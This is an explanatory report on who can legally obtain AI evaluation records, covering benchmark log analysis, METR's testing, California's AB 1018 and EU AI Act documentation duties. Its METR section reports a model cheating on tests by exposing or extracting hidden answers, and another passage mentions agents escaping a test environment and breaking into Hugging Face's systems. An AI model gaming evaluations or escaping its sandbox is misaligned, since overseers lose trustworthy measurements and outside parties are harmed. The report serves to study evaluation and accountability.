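# Rights to obtain AI evaluation records: developers, deployers and outside parties

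## What evaluation records are and who holds them

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model or system can do, how reliably it does it, or what harm it might cause. Companies evaluate their models before release, and universities, government institutes and non-profit groups run evaluations too. An evaluation record is any document or data that the testing produces, from a single score to the complete logs. Employers, regulators, courts and job applicants may want that record, but most of it usually stays with the company that built the model or an evaluator it hired.

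A model is a trained network that takes an input, such as a piece of text, and produces an output. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. A system is a model together with the instructions, tools and other software that make it usable. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts over many steps with little human input. Test results depend on the whole system, not only the model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a missing tool often raises an agent's performance by more than 10%.

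The developer is the organisation that builds or substantially modifies a model or system. The term for this in the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, is "provider". A downstream developer builds its own product on another developer's model. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work, such as an employer that uses one to screen job applicants. A company can be both developer and deployer. Everyone else is an outside party, including a person affected by a decision, a claimant in court, a regulator, a researcher or any member of the public. A separate evaluator tests models it is not responsible for and does not belong to any of their developers. How separate it is also depends on who chooses it, pays it and edits its reports.

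### From a single score to the logs

The smallest record is a score, such as 62% on a set of coding tasks. A reader can compare it to other scores with the same label, but has to trust that the label means the same thing each time.

A summary contains the main findings, which let a reader see whether the test is relevant to their intended use. A full report adds the methods and limits, such as the number of tasks, the scoring rule, the model's settings and the margin of error. With these, a reader can judge whether the method supports the conclusion, and another team can often repeat the test. The raw record contains the prompts, outputs, logs and grading of each answer. Only someone who has it can check that the model did what the report describes, or grade the answers again under a different rule.

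Evaluating an agent produces a long raw record, which Kirgis and colleagues divide into inputs (the task, the available tools and any standing instructions), execution (each reasoning step, command and error message) and outputs (the final submission and its grading). They also want the log to include the grader's instructions and decision, because graders make mistakes.

The researchers' main case is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent plays an airline's customer-service clerk and a second model plays the customer. The score was the share of tasks an agent solved on all five tries, averaged over 13 models. When the researchers read the logs, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine in which the expected answer conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with database or grading errors. When they dropped those tasks,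 the average rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The task faults look real, and nobody could have found them from the score. The researchers checked the flagged tasks by hand, and another team had already listed many of the same faults. These checks matter because the researchers had used very low success rates as a first sign of trouble, and dropping tasks that agents failed raises any average. The two figures imply that agents passed the dropped tasks less than 2% of the time.

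Logs can also show that a score is too high. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent whose built-in examples included actual test questions. The agent came from the official collection for the same family of benchmarks, and the researchers noticed the problem only when they analysed the logs after the evaluation.

Reading logs costs money, and researchers usually have another language model read them first. Kirgis and colleagues concede that this introduces errors, but argue that reading a few logs closely is still worth more than spending the same money on extra runs.

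### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a human would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

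METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

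METR's standard rule is to count a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data on several informative long tasks, and the estimate rose to 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). When it counted the attempts as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far outside the range that its tasks can reliably measure. METR does not regard any of these numbers as robust.

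A reader given only one score would not have known that the others existed. METR published all of them with the rule behind each, so its readers can see how much the score depends on the rule. To decide whether METR was right to call a particular attempt cheating, they would need the transcript of that attempt. They would also need the prompts, since METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The difficulty has continued since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, describes such capabilities as getting harder to measure.

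### Access to the model is something else

OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol to test, with the raw reasoning visible, but the test did not settle whether the model was significantly more capable than the best existing models on software and research tasks. METR still concluded that it was not, relying on the long-term trend and on records of other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company under examination.

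An outsider can run new tests with access to a model, or see what earlier tests found with access to a record. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades these two kinds of access separately. Model access ranges from black-box (send questions, read answers) through grey-box (some internal signals, or permission to train the model further on one's own data) to white-box (all the internals). Disclosure of a developer's internal evaluations ranges from bare assertions, through methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, to full reports and transcripts. In an earlier evaluation, for example, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own, which gave METR less information than a score would have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for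 source code, training data and internal evaluation results, and describes such access as highly limited so far.

An outsider can also have access to records but not to the model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days but could not query the main model involved. For that model, they depended on what OpenAI had recorded and was willing to show them.

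Goyal and colleagues also tested what an auditor gains from deeper model access, more queries and more computing power. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, which is roughly what a rejected job applicant would want to know. But access to the internals was decisive for detecting that a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

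Both tasks used small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so the size of the effects may not carry over to commercial systems. The researchers did not vary documentation or logs, which they name as possible extensions, so the experiments do not show how many queries a record could replace. The result on substituted responses still matters for records, because someone who holds only the record may have no way to tell whether it is genuine.

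### An invented example: the rejected applicant

In an invented case, a delivery company rejects a woman who applied for a dispatcher's job. Its personnel department had used a software vendor's screening tool, which reads each CV, scores it against the job description and ranks the applicants for a recruiter. The tool sends each CV, with the vendor's instructions, to a general-purpose model that an AI developer trained and sells. Before the developer released the model, an evaluator tested it for dangerous capabilities and some general kinds of bias, but the evaluator has never seen the hiring tool.

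| Party | Holds | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant (outside party) | Her CV and the rejection letter | Her score and rank, every test of the tool or the model, perhaps even the knowledge that software scored her |
| Employer (deployer) | The scores of all its applicants, the recruiters' decisions, the vendor's instructions for use and a summary of the vendor's tests | The full report and raw record of the vendor's tests, and nearly everything about the model inside the tool |
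| Vendor (downstream developer) | The tool's design, the raw record of its own tests, and general documentation from the model's developer | The raw record of the model's tests, and what recruiters did with the scores |
| Developer of the model | Training information, the raw record of its internal tests, and the evaluator's report | The vendor's tests, and the hiring decisions |
| Evaluator | The raw record of its own tests, and whatever the developer chose to share | The developer's other internal tests, and any record of the tool in use |

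In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through such a hiring tool with a bank's software and compliance teams. They traced the same path from the model's developer through the vendor and the personnel department to the applicants. Evaluators may also hold findings that they cannot pass on. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing a lab's confidential information without the lab's consent.

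The applicant most wants to know whether the tool gives equally qualified people different scores because of, say, their names or ages. The records in the table need not answer this. The evaluator tested the model without the vendor's instructions. The vendor may have tested the tool on CVs unlike those this employer receives, and the employer, which has the right CVs, may never have run a test. If so, she could obtain every record and learn only that nobody had tested for such differences on CVs like the employer's.

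### A gap in both directions

Suppose the tool has ranked applicants with foreign degrees lower since March. The employer can see the shift but doesn't know the cause, and the model's developer, which updated the model in March, can't see the rankings. Punzi and colleagues list changes to the underlying model, which the vendor doesn't control, among the events that could make an applicant's score inconsistent or unfair.

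NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, describes information that deployers, developers and affected people may lack. An employer might need to know whether the people in a system's training data resemble its own applicants. A developer that knows little about how customers use its product may make inaccurate claims about it or fail to mention its limits. People affected by a system may not know that AI is being used, which makes it hard for them to assert rights they already have. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) takes a similar view of auditing, in which internal teams have the deepest technical access, outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests miss, and no single actor sees everything.

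A deployer can know things about a system that its developer does not. In a small example from Kirgis and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo looked about equally capable on τ-Bench Airline, but in 13 tasks where the simulated customer kept pressing for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give way and break the airline's policy. A company with real customers would learn this from use if it kept track, whether or not any benchmark had measured it. One respondent quoted in NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024) wanted deployers to write down what they deployed, what had changed since development and what problems came up.

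Neither the developer of a general-purpose model nor the vendor of a hiring tool built on it can count on the other to answer a request for evaluation records. Punzi and colleagues point out that the developers of such models have the expertise, the means to run evaluations and the bargaining power. The vendor is still legally responsible for showing that its tool complies with the AI Act. The law and the vendor's contract determine what it can demand from the developer.

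Evaluators can also have less information than the developer, and the public less than the evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the aim that evaluators come to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. In November 2026, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR reported that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could set out its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He gave two reasons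 for them, commercial sensitivity and the risk of showing competitors how to speed up.

### What published results leave out

Developers and evaluators publish many results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked what information accompanied each one. They had based their list of what a report should contain on 52 papers about evaluation practice, and refined their tool through interviews with practitioners and policy staff.

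Most of the results cannot be rerun from the information that accompanies them. The researchers checked for only a few items. For an ordinary benchmark, these were the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's answers, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, they also included the software that ran the test, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required item. The plan and the limits were missing from every agent test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and someone else had published results. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

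The benchmarks themselves also had little documentation. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information the researchers looked for, such as what the test is meant to measure and what its limits are, although the score was always reported.

These figures cover what the researchers could collect from the public record, partly by automatic extraction, and their collection leans towards English-language tests and the most advanced models. A temperature setting missing from the public record may well be in a raw record that nobody outside the company has seen.

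Readers can rarely check one source against another. Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. Scores were more than 5% apart in 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporter, and in 94 of the narrower set of 181 groups where several organisations had reported on the same metric. The 5% threshold does not allow for chance variation between runs, so some of these disagreements may be noise, but a reader cannot tell which without the evaluation settings.

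## What a right to obtain a record consists of

Anyone who needs more than the published results has to ask the company or its evaluator, and either can refuse unless the person asking has a right to the record. Such a right means that the law lets one party require another to hand over a specific evaluation record.

The main parts of a right to obtain a record are who holds the right, who must provide the record, and which layer of the record is covered. The law may require automatic delivery or make the holder ask, and it may set a deadline. It may let the provider refuse or black out passages, and it may restrict what the recipient does with the document. There also has to be a remedy for a refusal.

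California's Assembly Bill 1018 shows how much each part matters. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025, and legislators rewrote most of it before it stalled in August 2026. It covered automated decision systems, meaning software whose scores, classifications or recommendations help decide matters such as who gets a job, a home or a loan. In the hypothetical case of the rejected applicant, the bill would have treated the hiring tool's vendor as the developer and the delivery company as the deployer.

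### Two rights in one bill

The 3 July 2025 text of California's AB 1018 required developers to make a "performance evaluation" of each system, and gave both deployers and the state's Attorney General a right to it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) summarises this text, and CalMatters' *AB 1018* reproduces it along with the later versions.

| Part | Deployer's right | Attorney General's right |
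|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The developer | The developer, the deployer or an auditor |
| Which record | The results of the latest performance evaluation | An unredacted copy of any performance evaluation, or of an auditor's study of the system in use |
| Delivery | Automatic, when the developer sells or licenses the system | On request |
| Deadline | None stated | 30 days |
| Permitted refusals | Reasonable redactions for trade secrets, with notice and a reason | None stated |
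| Limits on use | None stated | Sharing only with other enforcement bodies; no release under the Public Records Act |
| Remedy | Public authorities can sue for up to $25,000 per violation | The same, plus a further violation for each day of use without the document |

The bill gave the deployer no remedy of its own, so an employer whose vendor sent nothing had to rely on a public authority to sue. An employer that received no documentation and used the tool for decisions about more than 6,000 people in three years took on the developer's duties itself. This gave large deployers a good reason not to buy undocumented tools, but it did not help those that had already bought them.

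The Attorney General was in a much stronger position, because each day of use counted as a further violation and a month's delay could have added up to $750,000 in penalties.

Neither right clearly covered the raw record. The evaluation had to describe the system's purpose and approved uses, its expected accuracy and reliability, and any intended or likely differences in how it would treat or affect protected groups. The bill did not require developers to write down their test method or the number of cases, so even the Attorney General might have received conclusions without the means to check them. Only the developer's own auditor had a claim to any other available information it reasonably needed, except trade secrets.

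### Making the record and keeping it

These rights depended on companies also having duties to test their tools and keep the results, because a company cannot hand over results it never produced or has deleted.

The July text therefore required an evaluation before a new system's first use or sale, and by 1 January 2027 for systems already on the market. The developer had to repeat it at least once a year and after any change that materially altered what the system did.

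The developer also had to keep the results for as long as it used or offered the system, plus ten years. The same period applied to documents it gave to deployers, documents it exchanged with auditors, and records of what it had redacted. The requirement did not cover prompts, outputs or logs, so a developer could have deleted the raw record as soon as it finished the evaluation. If it had, an investigator two years later could have read the reported accuracy but could not have regraded the answers.

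### What such a right is not

Companies disclose many results voluntarily, but they choose what to release and can stop at any time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an experimental Amazon tool that gave job applicants one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The public learned of this from a Reuters report that relied on people familiar with the project. Because Amazon built the tool for itself and did not sell it, AB 1018 would not have required it to deliver an evaluation to a deployer, and only the Attorney General could have demanded one.

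A contract can give an employer the vendor's full report, or even its logs, if the employer negotiates for them. But the rejected applicant is not a party to that contract, and a small vendor may get little from the developer of a large model. Contracts can also block access, as confidentiality terms do for some evaluators.

Regulators often have a general power to demand documents in an investigation. The Attorney General's right under AB 1018 covered fewer documents, but was easier to use because it did not require suspicion of a violation. Either way, the record goes to the state, not to the person affected. AB 1018 exempted the Attorney General's copies from California's Public Records Act, so that person could not have used the act to get the evaluation.

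A right to an explanation concerns one decision. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 947, which regulates automated decisions about workers. According to National Law Review's *California's AI-in-the-Workplace Legislative Blitz* (2026), an employer that primarily relies on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker must describe, on request, the worker's own data that the system used. A dismissed worker might learn from this that the system had the wrong attendance record, but not how often it makes such mistakes or whether it makes more of them about older staff.

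Someone with a right to run their own tests can answer questions that the developer never asked, but those tests cannot show what the developer knew when it sold the tool, or how a version that the developer has since withdrawn behaved.

### Four hard cases

If nobody evaluated a tool, a right to the record produces, at best, an honest answer that there is none. That answer might help an employer choose between vendors, but the applicant can learn whether the tool is fair only if there is a duty to test it. Under the September 2025 text, which imposed such a duty, a developer that missed the deadline for its assessment could not use or sell the system until it had finished.

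Even a completed evaluation might not cover applicants like hers. The text of 3 July addressed this with a separate duty, which legislators deleted two weeks later. A deployer that used a system for decisions about more than 6,000 people in three years would have had to hire an independent auditor to compare the system's accuracy in use with the developer's predictions and look for unequal effects. But the auditor could have asked only for information that the deployer gathered in the ordinary course of business, so an employer that did not record its applicants' ethnicity might have had no data for comparing ethnic groups.

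Sometimes only the evaluator holds the record. If the law requires only the developer to hand it over, the developer can truthfully reply that it has nothing to give. AB 1018 avoided this problem for the Attorney General by naming auditors as well, but deployers could claim the performance evaluation only from the developer. The bill also required developers and deployers to keep what they exchanged with auditors but did not require auditors to keep anything, so working papers that an auditor never passed on could be lost. A law could prevent this by requiring every developer's contract with an evaluator to include a duty to keep and deliver the raw record.

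The record may also concern an earlier version of the system. The applicant needs a test of the version that scored her, but AB 1018 gave deployers the "most recent" evaluation, which might predate the version in use. The 3 July text limited this risk by requiring a new evaluation after each material change, but from 17 July the bill required only a yearly one. In the invented case, an update to the underlying model changed the rankings in March. Under the yearly rule, a vendor that had evaluated the tool in January could have kept supplying that evaluation until the following January. Even the stricter rule might not have helped, because it applied to changes "by the developer", and this change was made by the model's developer rather than the vendor.

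By the time a person complains, the latest evaluation may describe a newer version of the system than the one that scored them. The duty to keep records would have helped here, because the employer had to keep the documentation it had received and the Attorney General could request any evaluation made under the bill. The 2025 texts also required deployers to tell people the system's name and version number before a decision, which would have helped them identify the right record. Legislators removed that requirement in August 2026.

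A company can have its lawyers commission the tests and then claim that the results are privileged. In US law, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation. Under AB 1018, giving an unredacted evaluation to the Attorney General would not have waived any protection that "might otherwise exist". The Attorney General could have read the evaluation while the company continued to claim privilege against an applicant who sued.

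The clause did not settle whether the evaluation was privileged in the first place. A company would probably struggle to claim privilege for a document that a statute required it to write every year. It would have a better argument for additional tests that its lawyers had requested, and those might be the tests that found the problem.

### How the right disappeared

Legislators amended the bill four times after 3 July 2025. They kept the language about developers, deployers and documentation but eventually removed the evaluation.

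| Text | What the developer had to make | What the deployer received | What the Attorney General could demand | How long the developer kept its records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2025 | A performance evaluation before release, every year and after material changes, with an independent audit | The latest results, minus trade secrets | An unredacted copy within 30 days | Period of use or sale plus 10 years |
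| 17 July 2025 | A performance evaluation before release and every year, with an audit from 2030 | The latest results, minus trade secrets | An unredacted copy within 30 days | The same |
| 5 September 2025 | An impact assessment before release and every year, with an audit from 2030 | A high-level summary of the latest results | An unredacted copy within 30 days | Period of use or sale plus 5 years |
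| 21 August 2026 | No evaluation | Instructions and technical information | No evaluation | The same period, but only for documents given to deployers and records of redactions |
| 28 August 2026 | No evaluation | The same, with updates after a substantial modification | No evaluation | The same |

After the change of name in September 2025, an "impact assessment" still had to cover accuracy, reliability and differences between groups, but it no longer had to cover the effects of fine-tuning (training a system further on additional data) or the developer's measures against unexpected discrimination. The new name can confuse anyone comparing the drafts, because in the text of 3 July "impact assessment" meant the auditor's study of a system in use.

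The same amendment made a much bigger change by replacing "the results" with "a high-level summary of the results", a phrase the bill did not define. A vendor could have written that it expected no unequal effects, and the employer would have had no way to judge the test behind that statement. Legislators also struck the clause that let developers redact what they gave to deployers, but developers lost little by this if they could decide what went into the summary. The Attorney General kept the right to the whole document.

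The amendment of 21 August 2026 removed the duty to assess, and with it the audit, the deployer's summary and the Attorney General's 30-day right. It also dropped a ban on advertising performance that a system's latest assessment did not support. Deployers would still have received instructions for use, a description of whether and how they could fine-tune the system, and any technical information they needed to comply with the bill. They would not ordinarily have needed test results to comply, because their remaining duties were mainly to notify people, explain decisions, correct personal data and hear appeals.

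A week later, legislators made the Attorney General the only authority that could sue. Until 2030, if a violation seemed fixable, the Attorney General would usually have had to give the company 60 days to fix it before suing.

The remaining right was mostly a right to an explanation. Someone who received an unfavourable decision could ask which personal characteristics the system had assessed, which factors had weighed most and whether a human had reviewed the output. The deployer had 30 business days to answer and could redact trade secrets. The rejected applicant might not have received even this explanation, because from September 2025 the bill exempted systems that sorted CVs by genuine job qualifications from these post-decision disclosures.

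### The objections and the outcome

The union SEIU California and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored the bill. Bauer-Kahan argued that unrepresentative data and flawed design can lead automated systems to discriminate, and that the people affected often cannot see what part a system played. This was her third attempt at such a law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes the independent audits as a controversial addition that her earlier bills lacked. It also reports that a coalition of trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, raised objections about the bill's breadth, workability and cost. Other opponents included the Consumer Technology Association and the American Staffing Association.

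Public bodies also use automated systems, and their cost estimates strengthen the objections. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) includes an estimate that local agencies might together spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The University of California's health systems expected to spend $42 million initially and about $24 million a year afterward. The State Water Board complained that the definition of an automated decision system was vague enough to cover Excel workbooks.

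A duty to supply documents is less effective against a developer that does not need the customer's business. Universities, non-profits and the state of Virginia develop the tools that California courts use to assess defendants before trial. These developers had little financial reason to comply with the bill, so the courts feared having to stop using the tools.

The estimates come from bodies that would have had to comply, and they cover notices, appeals, training and staff as well as testing. None of them includes a separate cost for handing over an existing evaluation, which would presumably be cheap. The expensive duties were making the record and dealing with the people affected.

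Legislators met some of these objections by narrowing the bill. In September 2025 they exempted spreadsheets, as well as generative AI systems not intended or advertised for consequential decisions. In the hiring example, this would probably have freed the developer of the general-purpose model from any duties and left the vendor responsible for the tool. In August 2026 they removed pretrial release and sentencing from the bill, which answered the courts' complaint. They also removed the duty to assess, even for hiring.

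The bill had passed the Assembly by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025 and cleared two Senate committees. On 12 September 2025, Bauer-Kahan paused it until 2026. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) says the pause was for further talks with stakeholders and the governor's office. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributes the delay partly to the technology industry's concerns. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, counted more than 70 opponents.

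AB 1018 almost certainly died without a final vote in the Senate. The last action CalMatters lists is from 30 August 2026, when the Senate ordered the bill to third reading, the stage at which it votes on passage. The legislature's session ended the next day, according to Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* (2026). If the Senate had passed the bill, it would have had to return to the Assembly for agreement to the amendments. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) for 31 August and 1 September lists many bills that returned this way, but not AB 1018. The bill had carried over after it was paused in 2025, but it could not carry over again because 2026 was the second year of a two-year session.

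## What deployers and developers can obtain from each other

The early texts of AB 1018 would have given employers the results of their vendors' tests. The general argument for such a right has three premises:

1. A deployer answers for the harm that a system causes in use.
2. It cannot judge the risk of that harm without evidence from tests.
3. The developer already holds that evidence and can share it cheaply.

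If all of this is true, a duty to share evaluation records puts little burden on the developer and lets the deployer see what risk it is taking on. Every step of this argument faces good objections, and some of them change what the right should cover.

### Who answers for the harm

In the invented hiring case, the employer chose the tool and rejected the applicant. The EU AI Act treats hiring tools as "high-risk", a category that covers AI in listed fields, such as employment and education, and in certain regulated products. Article 26 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, requires deployers of high-risk systems to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use. The US House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, would prohibit both developers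 and deployers from using an algorithm in a way that unjustifiably excludes a protected group.

Deployers share this responsibility with developers. Only the employer can decide which jobs to use the tool for, how much weight recruiters give its ranking, and when to switch it off. To make any of these decisions well, it needs to know how the tool fails. A developer could argue that the more the law holds it responsible for the tool, the less the employer needs its records, but the employer would still have to make these decisions.

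Some employers will not want to see the evaluation records, because an employer that has read a report of lower scores for older applicants cannot later plead ignorance. A right that the employer has to invoke therefore mainly helps people who apply to careful employers. Automatic delivery, which AB 1018 would have required, avoids this problem.

### Could deployers run their own tests?

An employer with access to the tool can take 500 CVs, change only the names, and compare the scores without the vendor's help. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries helped more than access to a model's internals, which supports this objection.

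Even an employer that does its own testing usually has to choose a tool before it can test one thoroughly, and it cannot run a full trial of every product on the market. Tests with invented CVs reveal only the effects of characteristics that somebody thought to vary. Results from real applicants could reveal other effects, but there may be too few applicants for the employer to detect them.

A vendor with many customers, or with a large test set, can detect differences that a single customer can't. Suppose 400 people apply to the delivery company in a year, 40 of them with foreign degrees, and the recruiters shortlist 10% of those 40 and 20% of the others. The standard error of the gap is √(0.1 × 0.9/40 + 0.2 × 0.8/360), or about 5.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap therefore runs from just below zero to about 20 points, so the employer could not rule out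 chance. If data from ten such employers showed the same gap, the interval would be roughly 7 to 13 points, and chance would be a poor explanation.

Employers may also lack the information they need to design a good test. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a paper about outside bodies that would check AI systems, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that companies using other people's AI need to evaluate it in their own setting but rarely have the information from the developer to do so. They give no figures, and some are affiliated with organisations that evaluate AI, which would benefit from more demand for such tests. The claim is still plausible, because a tester who knows that a tool struggles with two-column CVs can check for that from the start.

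So a deployer can learn a good deal without the developer's records, but it learns more slowly and misses more.

### Does a general test predict a specific use?

An employer that obtained the evaluator's full report on the general-purpose model would learn almost nothing about how the hiring tool ranks dispatchers.

Kalkar and colleagues would go further and stop anyone from automatically applying a finding to another setting, workflow, group of users or country. They argue that a system's performance and risks change with its configuration and use. In their example, one model both screens job applicants and drafts emails, and only the screening may need an independent evaluation.

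This is a strong objection to giving every deployer the records of the underlying model, but it is much weaker against a right to the records of the hiring tool itself, which the vendor presumably tested on CVs.

An employer that deploys a vendor's AI tool has reason to demand more than a summary of the tool's evaluation, because it can tell whether a test applies to its own case only if it knows the test's conditions. If it reads only "94% accurate", it cannot tell whether the vendor tested the tool on warehouse staff or on surgeons. With the full report it can, and it might reasonably conclude that the figure is of no use to it. Kalkar and colleagues want a verification record to identify the system's version and components, its permitted and excluded uses, the people it affects, the data it takes in, and anything the evaluator left out.

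### Bargaining, cost and competitors

Buyers who value test results could insist on them in the contract. A bank that buys 20,000 licences may well get the full report, and a vendor that refuses to provide it may lose the sale.

The delivery company and its vendor have less influence. Punzi and colleagues argue that restrictions on confidential information can be proportionate and still leave the vendor without the evidence it needs. Their partner was a bank, which suggests that the problem is not confined to small firms. However, they base their conclusion on an analysis of the rules and do not report a negotiation in which a developer refused to share something, so it is unclear how often bargaining fails.

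An employer might also rationally accept weaker documentation for a lower price if it expects few rejected applicants to complain.

There is little downside to sharing an existing report, but the raw record may contain real people's CVs. A vendor that gives every customer the test questions in that record may also be unable to reuse them, because someone could tune a later system to pass them.

A rival software company could buy one licence for its own hiring, request the full report and learn which tests the vendor runs and where its product is weak. But customers most need to know about some of the weaknesses a vendor would like to hide from rivals, such as a tendency to underrate older applicants. Rather than let the vendor refuse everyone, a law could limit what the recipient does with the report or let an outside auditor read the sensitive parts.

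Given these objections, the argument supports a deployer's right to the full report on the system it buys and to enough information to test that system further. The case for a general right to the model developer's records is much weaker.

### The model's developer and the vendor under EU law

The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare two sets of documentation, one for public authorities and one for companies that want to build on the model. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

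The set of documents for authorities describes how the developer trained and tested the model and includes "the results of its evaluation". The developer must keep it up to date and provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models.

The set for downstream developers must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. It must contain at least the items listed on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policies, its architecture and number of parameters, the formats of its inputs and outputs, and the technical means needed to integrate it. The list also includes information on the data used for testing, where applicable, but not evaluation results, so a vendor could be entitled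 to know where the test data came from without being entitled to know how the model performed on it.

*Annex XI*, on the Act's reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents of the authorities' set. One part applies to all general-purpose models, and the detail required depends on the model's size and risk. Another part applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and requires developers to describe their evaluation strategies, including the results.

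The Act therefore expressly entitles the authorities, but not downstream developers, to evaluation results. A vendor could still argue for some of them, because Annex XII sets only a minimum. If the model scores CVs written in a second language less reliably, the vendor can hardly have a good understanding of its limitations without knowing this. The developer could reply that legislators included the results in the documentation for authorities but left them out of the documentation for vendors, which is also subject to trade secret protection. The wording favours the vendor if it needs to know about one relevant weakness, but not if it demands all the results.

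The developer of a free and open-source model owes neither set if the model's weights, architecture and usage information are public and the model does not have systemic risk. A vendor that builds on such a model can at least examine and test the model itself.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its *Transparency Chapter* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), signatories commit to documenting everything listed in a Model Documentation Form, which indicates whether each item is meant for downstream developers, the AI Office or national authorities. Signatories must also publish contact details for requests.

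The most useful commitment for a vendor is that a signatory developer must supply information beyond what the form provides if the vendor needs it to understand the model or comply with the Act. The developer must do this within a reasonable time, and within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. It can still protect trade secrets, and the vendor has to show that it needs the information. A request for every test would probably fail, but a specific question, such as whether the developer tested the March update for changes in how the model reads foreign qualifications, has a better chance.

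Signatories keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, but they promise downstream developers only the most recent version. A vendor investigating last year's scores would have to ask for the earlier version as additional information.

Punzi and colleagues find that the form largely follows the two annexes and so leaves the vendor with much the same gap in test results. The Code covers the extra documentation for systemic-risk models, including evaluation results, in a separate chapter on safety and security. A developer that does not sign the Code must show compliance in some other way, which Punzi and colleagues think leaves it broad discretion over what to share.

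A toolkit that the same researchers wrote for companies that build hiring software shows how much evidence a vendor might need. It turns seven articles and one annex of the Act into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question is whether the vendor can see the whole computation behind a candidate's score, including the parts that another company's model performs. Another is what information the vendor has about that model, such as evaluation results. If the model is closed, the vendor can answer partly from its own experiments, such as deleting one item from a CV and measuring the change in the score, but it depends on the developer for the rest. The researchers have not yet studied how the toolkit works for companies in practice, so it shows what a careful vendor might ask but not what regulators will accept.

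The vendor can also know less about its own product than the regulator. A national authority checking the hiring tool can obtain the model's documentation through the AI Office where strictly necessary. The authority could then question the vendor about evaluation results the vendor has never seen.

### The contract that the Act requires

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the developer of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with any company that supplies a part of it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the developer needs to comply fully with the Act. Since the July 2026 amendments, the text has named AI models among the parts covered.

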